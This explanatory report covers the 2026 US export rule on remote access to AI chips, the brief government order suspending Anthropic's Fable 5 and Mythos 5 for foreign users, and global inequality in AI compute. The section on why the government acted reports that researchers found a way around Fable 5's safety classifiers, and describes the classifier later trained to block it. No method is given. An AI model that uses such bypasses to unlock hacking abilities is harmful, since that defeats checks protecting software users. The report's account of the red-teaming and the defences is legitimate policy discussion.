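An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Since it already has its current chips, the main threat is that it won't get the next generation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the agency's published opinions has good reason to object to any penalty for what it did before November.

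The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos each user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. That argument is reasonable if the threat is weapons design or hacking, but less so if it includes influence on public opinion, which is the American worry about TikTok.

The exemption could preserve a lot of business in South-East Asia. In 2024, Malaysia's trade minister said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, planned to spend about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) on an AI hub in the country, including more data-centre capacity in Johor. But ByteDance also develops large language models, and the chips it uses to recommend videos can also train those models. The data-centre operator would have to know which task its customer was running, and many customers don't want the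 operator to see that.

The rule also covers companies from poor embargoed countries such as Haiti and South Sudan, though few of them are likely to want 760 H100s. A company that did want that many could not expect a licence to buy them, so renting abroad was its only realistic option.

### Who needs a licence in the five countries?

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips are going. The table compares some typical H100 purchases before and after the rule.

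| Purchase | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys chips to serve Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence |
| An American company buys chips for its data centre in Malaysia, to serve Malaysian customers | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Either company buys chips to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese AI developer | Generally no licence | Licence |
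| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips for use in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| An Indian company buys chips for use in India and has no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence |

The monthly reports are a condition of the exemption for American companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies from allied countries don't qualify, so a Japanese or French cloud company building in Johor needs a licence just as a Malaysian one does.

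This gives American companies an advantage over local ones. In 2023, the Malaysian conglomerate YTL announced a roughly $4.3 billion plan with Nvidia for AI data centres in Johor. YTL now must wait for a BIS decision before it can get more advanced chips. Microsoft, which is also building in Johor, can order the same chips as soon as it has the money and the space. Even if BIS approves every application from YTL, customers who need computing power by a certain date may prefer the supplier that can promise delivery. Banks may also charge more to finance a building that could stand empty while the owner waits for a licence.

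The security argument for the exemption is that American courts can punish an American parent company much more easily than a small Singaporean firm with unknown owners, and that such a parent has a large business to lose. But YTL also has a large business and a long public record, so where a company has its headquarters is only a rough guide to its reliability. BIS could have exempted any operator that passed an inspection and accepted regular audits, as it planned to do for approved operators under the AI Diffusion Rule.

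Malaysian hospitals and start-ups may hardly notice the difference, because they can rent the same chips from Microsoft. The country as a whole loses part of the profits and some control over its computing power. Local companies can still supply land, buildings and electricity to an American company that owns the chips. This arrangement is less suitable for a government that wants to keep tax or health records on servers owned by a domestic company.

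The stricter checks at chip factories now affect designers in the five countries too. Malaysia has the most obvious reason to worry. In 2025 it agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for help building a chip design industry, and the rule could make that investment less valuable.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with several penalties, including new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It could put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It also mentions import restrictions, so a country that fails to police a few data centres could find it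 harder to sell the United States products unrelated to AI.

### How good is the case against the five countries?

BIS says it requires the licences because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. Its wider concern is that Chinese companies could use the chips to develop AI for better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Public attention has mostly focused on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips. Passing controlled chips on to China without a licence was already illegal, but selling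 remote access to them was generally allowed until November. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion.

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost three times the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years. Even the lowest figure would be enough for a large training cluster. But a decision to single out the five countries depends on how much of the traffic passed through each of them, which the estimate doesn't show.

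On rented chips, Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the US government neither enforced nor replaced its old rule. Much of this may have been legal. The report shows that Chinese demand for foreign data centres was large, but it is weak evidence of whether Malaysian or Thai companies were breaking the rules.

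Nvidia's accounts probably make Singapore look more involved in chip smuggling than it is. Customers there accounted for 18 per cent of the company's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but Nvidia shipped less than 2 per cent of its sales by value to Singapore, because many international companies pay their bills through the country. Still, some smuggling seems to involve Singapore. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use a set of servers, which had then gone to Malaysia.

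Both governments had acted before the rule. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports and transit of American AI chips. A permit system helps only if officials catch people who ignore it, so the American government could reasonably have wanted more. But that government might also have rewarded countries that could show results from enforcement. If a country gets the same treatment whether or not it prosecutes smugglers, its leaders have less reason to pay for inspectors.

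Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries. Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain by geography, since it is far from the main smuggling routes through South-East Asia. Brazil does have a large Chinese project, a data centre in the state of Ceará. TikTok said in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) in it. It is unclear whether this influenced the decision.

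Renting chips to Chinese companies can't have been the only criterion for the list either. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Osaka through a Japanese company. The worldwide part of the rule would now apply to this arrangement, but Japanese companies can still buy chips for other customers without a licence. Officials may trust Japan to prevent smuggling, or may not want to upset a close ally. A published standard would let Malaysia and Brazil see which reason applied and how they could get off the list.

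### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times also questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. An inspector can detect smuggling by visiting a data centre and counting the chips, but rented chips stay in the building, so a count doesn't show who uses them. For that, inspectors need the operator's contracts and network records, and a Chinese developer can rent through a shell company in a third country. BIS can demand records as a condition of a licence, which is probably the main benefit of licensing data centres in the five countries.

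The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who now have to interpret terms such as "linked data centres" therefore did not write them.

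According to Reuters, the Commerce Department wanted to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored smuggling and failed to limit Chinese use of foreign data centres. The government issued the rule just as President Trump was leaving for China to meet President Xi Jinping. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

The concern about diversion is real, but the timing suggests that the rule could also become part of a bargain with Beijing, as chip restrictions did in 2025. Malaysia and Thailand would then gain or lose access because of negotiations they had no part in.

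### What happens to Chinese developers and their foreign landlords?

Reuters expects the rule to hurt Chinese companies that train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips.

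A delay that long would be a considerable success for the control, judged by its own aim. But this is the worst case for Moonshot, and the rule leaves several ways to avoid it. BIS may grant some licences, and smaller rentals don't need one. Chinese companies can also apply to import H200s. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises this because it gives China more powerful chips than it would otherwise have. The United States is making it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips in Malaysia but easier for them to buy some of the same chips for use at home.

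Slower progress at Moonshot would also affect people outside China. Anyone can download the published version of Kimi K3, so a university in Kenya or Peru with enough chips can run it without asking an American or Chinese company for access. If the next version comes out six months later, the university has to wait too, unless an equally good open model appears from somewhere else. American officials might consider the delay justified, and some would welcome the chance for those users to switch to American models.

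Data centres in Johor that depend on Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, reduce what they rent to Chinese companies to below 12 million TPP, or find other customers. The chips they already own can stay in Malaysia, so some of this computing power may become available to local companies, perhaps at lower prices. That would help Malaysian users in the short term, but it would also leave the operators with less money for the next generation of chips, just as they start needing permission to buy it.

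## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that day. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful. The order applied to people using a model over the internet, whereas the chip rule of November 2026 applies to the hardware in a data centre.

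Few people abroad could use Anthropic's strongest model even before the order, because the company had begun choosing its users in April.

### Anthropic chooses its partners

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

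US organisations were not guaranteed access. Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US banks and power plants, still lacked the model in late April, although other federal agencies had it. British organisations were among the first abroad to be offered it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) described plans to extend access to British financial institutions.

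On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The company did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) repeats a list from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country on it, and none of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

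Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair to a widely used program protects customers in many countries. But it favours large software makers, which are mostly in rich countries. Most countries have fewer than 100 million people, so an attack on a tax or hospital system used in only one of them could not affect that many.

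The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join. It would have been the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

### From general release to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The main safeguards in Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

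Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but they lost access too because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. Its weaker models stayed available.

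The shutdown cut off some analysts at the US National Security Agency from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users of the older Mythos Preview kept access, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. This may be because the letter named only the two newer models.

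On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). For a few days, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use while Fable 5 was not. This makes some sense, since officials knew who would be using Mythos 5.

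The same day, OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. The company called it a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations at first.

### Why did the government act?

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's case as presented by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. He considered the finding grave and spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon".

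Anthropic considered the security concern behind the suspension minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up only a few simple flaws, all already known. The company said it had never claimed that its safeguards were perfect and expected people to find narrow ways around them. It was trying to make a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, very difficult to find.

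After two weeks of work with the government, Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If these results are right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone in China.

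Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted the order lifted, so the results are not neutral evidence. But the government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extremely strong.

The company then trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to a weaker model. Fable 5 was therefore slightly less useful than before when users everywhere regained access.

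Officials may also have been worried about China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) adds two explanations that were being discussed in the industry. One was that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version without the White House's permission. The other was a long-running quarrel over Anthropic's attempt to limit how the Pentagon used its models.

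The order fits the worry about China better than the worry about safeguards. American criminals could use a bypass as easily as foreign ones, so barring foreigners would not have solved that problem even if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from Americans. The worry about safeguards also does less to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was open only to vetted organisations. A fear that Chinese spies had gained access would explain that, but it would explain a ban on Canadians only if officials thought the spies were posing as customers from other countries.

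Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide which models to control. A government can control a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not, which was the basis of Anthropic's defence. Or it can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if similar models are already in use, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second approach is easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But it would also have covered GPT-5.5 and several other models, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict, according to Rozenshtein.

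James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks officials overstated the danger from the start. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to those of the United States, and that the deeper problem is flawed commercial software, which the ban did nothing to fix. His argument is persuasive for foreign intelligence services, but less so for criminals, who lack a national hacking agency's staff and could gain much more from a strong model.

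### Was the order legal?

The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In it, the Commerce Department relied on two powers:

1. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Under its own regulations, it can tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, such as China, Russia or Venezuela.

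The second power fits the fear of Chinese spying. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. But the rule applies to a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that officials did not explain which military-intelligence uses they had in mind. Commerce had used such letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

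The power over emerging technologies is a more natural basis for a worldwide order, but to use it the government would have to establish that a model is legally "technology" and that letting someone use it is an export.

Information counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The legal definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed.

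The question of access is harder for the government, because companies had long relied on the three BIS opinions that using software over a network is not an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that even a brief look at an item does not necessarily count as a release. Users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or source code.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have meant to control:

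- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so a licence requirement would have affected foreign employees and hardly any customers. Some of those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** Even if some answers were controlled technology, that would justify a ban on the whole model only if the safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.
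- **Any use of the model.** This is what the letter seems to have covered, and it has the weakest basis in earlier practice.

The pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would settle part of this. Critics of the order infer from the bill that BIS does not already have the power it would grant. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has. The bill also would not decide whether a general-purpose model is controlled technology.

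Anthropic might have had a defence, since the rules exempt software that a company has widely distributed. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible, although customers had access to Fable 5 but never received a copy. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and start-up that makes litigation software, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had developers working from Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports, and that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority. It also made a free-speech argument, comparing the model's answers to the books and films that US sanctions law exempts.

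Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on the issues. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The Commerce Department could send a similar letter at any time, and a company that received one would have to choose between obeying and risking a penalty while its lawyers contested the letter.

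BIS has since been more cautious about remote access. In the November rule, it licensed the chips in a data centre but left renting them unregulated, which is consistent with its old opinions. The rule doesn't withdraw the claim BIS made in June.

### What people abroad lost

Businesses that had built the two models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks and usually had no claim against Anthropic, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. Companies normally prepare for a supplier's technical failure or bankruptcy, but here the law forbade a working supplier to serve them.

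The commercial damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many companies to become dependent on it, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. An essay from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was not a "kill switch" for Europe, because Europeans lost two models but kept the rest of Anthropic's service.

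Organisations that used Mythos to look for weaknesses had no close substitute. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European members of Project Glasswing, and NATO, lost access without notice and were given no date for its return. It includes ENISA among those that lost access, although the agency still seems to have been negotiating access at the time. There is no public estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired because of the interruption.

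The order also treated close allies and rivals alike, which no American chip control had done. A British intelligence analyst needed the same licence as a Chinese one.

### Allied governments ask for access

The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. The European Union opened its own talks with Washington.

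The order came three days before a summit of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, in the French town of Evian. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron said there that it was a "good thing" for American officials to recognise that the strongest models could be dangerous, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government turned access on and off like a light switch. He mainly proposed that allied security agencies work together directly, and he promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks at the summit about giving the most advanced models to foreign "trusted partners".

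Two days earlier, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) had called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal, and proposed that Europe become more independent in digital technology.

The summit may have helped, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump there, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. It is hard to tell how much the allies' complaints contributed, because American companies and officials had also lost access to the models and wanted it back.

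Governments outside this circle had much less opportunity to object. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended parts of the summit as guests. Most countries whose citizens the order covered were not there, and nearly all the reported negotiations involved Europe, Britain or Canada's fellow G7 members.

Lewis expects lasting damage to the reputation of American suppliers and says that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic ones, but he gives no figures for customers who left. Froman says these customers must choose between American models that they might lose at any moment and domestic or open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. Anthropic's position is closer to its critics' than the dispute might suggest. It wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

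### Who can use the strongest models now?

Since July, customers abroad have generally gained access to the public versions of the best American models at about the same time as Americans. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The technology site tbreak confirmed that the release included customers in the United Arab Emirates. Fable 5.2 has since replaced it as Anthropic's strongest public model.

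OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages two days after Fable 5.1 came out. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying subscribers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The order depended on the type of customer, and OpenAI did not announce any bar on foreigners. It kept the most powerful hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. By 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute had published tests of it with the safeguards turned off, so at least one foreign government body has had unusually deep access.

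Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted organisations. Security teams and life scientists can apply through two separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company does not say that applicants must be American, and it does not say how many approved applicants are abroad.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only where Fable's safeguards apply. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. A foreign university that wants help with climate data therefore loses almost nothing by using Fable, the public version. But a security team at a foreign bank may lose a great deal, because the safeguards block work such as finding exploitable flaws.

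ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began talks with Anthropic in late May and started testing Mythos 5 about three months after the model's release, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The British institute reportedly didn't get that version either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos 5.

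The June order explains only part of ENISA's wait. It lasted 18 days, while negotiations over the nature and scope of the agency's access took months. The US government still had influence after the order ended. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted, it said it was still coordinating with the government on when to restore its international partners' access. It also promised US officials computing power for their tests and early access to future models that matter for national security. ENISA had to argue for access to each version separately, and the European Commission lobbied on its behalf. A hospital group or central bank in a smaller country would have to apply without that help.

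## How unequal is access to compute and models, and why?

More than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, most of it in the United States. Access to finished models is less unequal. Export controls are part of the reason China has so much less computing power than the United States. Most of the poorest countries are limited much less by export controls than by a lack of money and electricity for a large cluster.

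### Where the computing power is

The usual figure is that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, uses the figure, and *Sovereign by necessity* takes it from CNAS. Although CNAS updated the index in August 2026, the figure dates from May 2025.

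*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates each country's share of capacity by adding up the rated speeds of the chips in publicly reported large clusters. Pilz and colleagues think they found only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, but they believe the country shares are about right. They counted a cluster only if, when it opened, it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading cluster. The leading cluster had 200,000 chips by March 2025, so a new cluster of 1,000 H100s in Nairobi would have been too small to count.

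Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses mainly customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. All other countries together have about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the older data. The change in method probably explains most of the difference, because the US share is still growing. The Taiwanese news outlet SunMedia reports that the United States took 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

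Smuggling makes the figures for individual countries less reliable. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. If the customs-based figure misses all of these chips, China's real share is closer to 15 per cent. Malaysia's share may be too high for the same reason. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

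Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute, puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Combining that with Epoch's shares gives a rough idea of the gap per person:

| Place | Share of AI compute | People per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 28 |
| China | 10% | 820 |
| Everywhere else | 18% | 2,100 |

The last row combines countries as different as Japan and Malawi, so a count by country shows more of the variation. Three Oxford researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and virtually no computing power for training modern models in more than 150, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the number of host countries at 33 and adds that Africa and South America have a handful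 of centres each. The researchers counted what large cloud companies offered for rent, so their count would not include a cluster that a university keeps for its own staff.

Some countries host data centres that lack the best chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, separates countries whose cloud centres have chips suited to training advanced models from countries whose chips are better suited to running finished ones. A government in the second group may be able to regulate how companies use AI locally, but it has little influence over how developers train it.

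### Owning, renting and using

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The figures exclude chips smuggled into China, but Epoch AI doubts that these add up to the millions China would need to come close to the American companies.

Some of the five companies' chips are abroad, so a country can host a large data centre and control very little of it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reaches that conclusion after studying 775 data centres outside the United States. The share of computing power owned by public bodies has fallen everywhere. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, governments and universities owned about 60 per cent in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025. Even in the United States, most universities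 can't train a frontier model on their own machines.

Renting gives many more people access to chips, because a researcher in Ghana can use chips in Ireland if the law lets them send their data abroad. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for each chip, adapting a small open-weight model may take one chip for a day, which would cost about $70. Small projects are therefore possible even in places where nobody could afford to buy a server. But renting a server with eight H100s costs about $17,000 a month, which is at least 15 years of average income in any country that the World Bank classes as low-income.

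The country shares show where chips are, not who uses them, so it is hard to say how unequal access to rented chips is. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, for example, leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Foreign customers also use some of the chips in the United States. Access to computing power is therefore probably somewhat more even than the table suggests.

Finished models have spread more widely than chips. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme report which found that about 5 per cent of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income ones. That is a gap of at least 13 times. The United States has about 75 times as many chips per person as the "everywhere else" group, even though that group includes many rich countries.

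The UN figures count users but don't measure how much each one uses AI, so a nurse who asks a free chatbot one question a week counts as much as a programmer who runs several paid agents all day. Anthropic's Economic Index measured the amount of use in September 2025. Singapore used the company's models 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would suggest, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold gap. Anthropic's models are especially popular with programmers, so the gap may be smaller for other chatbots.

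Price is one reason access is unequal. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is more than a fifth of average income in any low-income country. Free versions and cheaper plans help, but they usually have lower usage limits or weaker models.

### The gap before October 2022

The United States was far ahead in computing power before it restricted exports of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues found that it had about 70 per cent of the computing power in their data at the start of 2019, and China about 20 per cent. By March 2025 the figures were about 75 and 15 per cent. All other countries together had about 10 per cent both times. These shares are rough, because one more large cluster could change them noticeably. Most of the largest systems in 2019 were also government machines for scientific research, so the American lead then is not quite comparable to the lead American companies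 have now.

China's share changed more than those two dates show. It seems to have reached about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, before the controls, and then fallen sharply, though Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise to 40 per cent was real or a result of their patchy data. Even if the fall was real, the controls may not have caused all of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule, and American companies then began spending far more on AI. That would have reduced China's share even if Chinese companies could have bought every chip they wanted.

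Germany, France, Britain and Japan are a better test of what can happen without controls, because their companies could buy advanced chips without a licence throughout this period. All four are rich and have reliable electricity, and several were important in older kinds of supercomputing, but they now have a marginal share of AI clusters. In the March 2025 data, the European Union had the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and the United States 850,000, or 17 times as many.

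Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to the companies that already dominated cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68 per cent of that market in 2019. They had the customers and data centres to make use of AI chips, and the money to keep buying them. A rich region can fall a long way behind even when no one restricts what it buys, as Europe has.

### Money, electricity and customers

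*The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) projects that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

Public money does little to reduce this inequality. Ten governments account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment in the CNAS index, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the first computing projects in sub-Saharan Africa that the index tracks, in Ghana and South Africa, date only from the first half of 2026.

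One of them, at the University of Cape Town, has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million to serve researchers at several African universities. At $30,000 per chip, the whole grant would buy 140 H100s and leave nothing for servers, storage or staff. The largest American companies together will spend that much about every three minutes this year.

Even if a country received chips for free, it would need a steady power supply to run them. The Tony Blair Institute (2024) reported that sub-Saharan African countries have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Batteries and generators can protect a small server room, at extra cost, but they are not a workable solution for a frontier cluster. The leading cluster in March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, more than all of Liberia's power stations can produce.

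Companies also build where they expect customers who can pay. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, despite a home market of more than a billion people. A developer in Senegal or Laos has a far smaller home market. Engineers tend to move to the companies with the most chips and the highest pay, which makes it harder to start a competitor elsewhere. UN Trade and Development's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, did 40 per cent of the world's corporate research and development.

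These causes reinforce one another, so assigning each a percentage of the inequality makes little sense. Ereli considers the barriers in the poorest countries mainly material: unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, too few technical staff and too little capital. That seems right for owning chips, but for using models, electricity and internet connections matter most because the user doesn't need to build anything.

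The chip shortage of 2026 has made it harder for small buyers to get chips. CNAS calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast companies can add computing power, and *Sovereign by necessity* describes shortages of both AI processors and memory chips. A supplier that can't fill every order has good reason to serve its largest customers first. A university may then have to wait even if it has the money and the legal right to buy.

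The shortage also affects people who only want to use a chatbot, because phones need memory too. For many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is the only way to use AI. The market researcher IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

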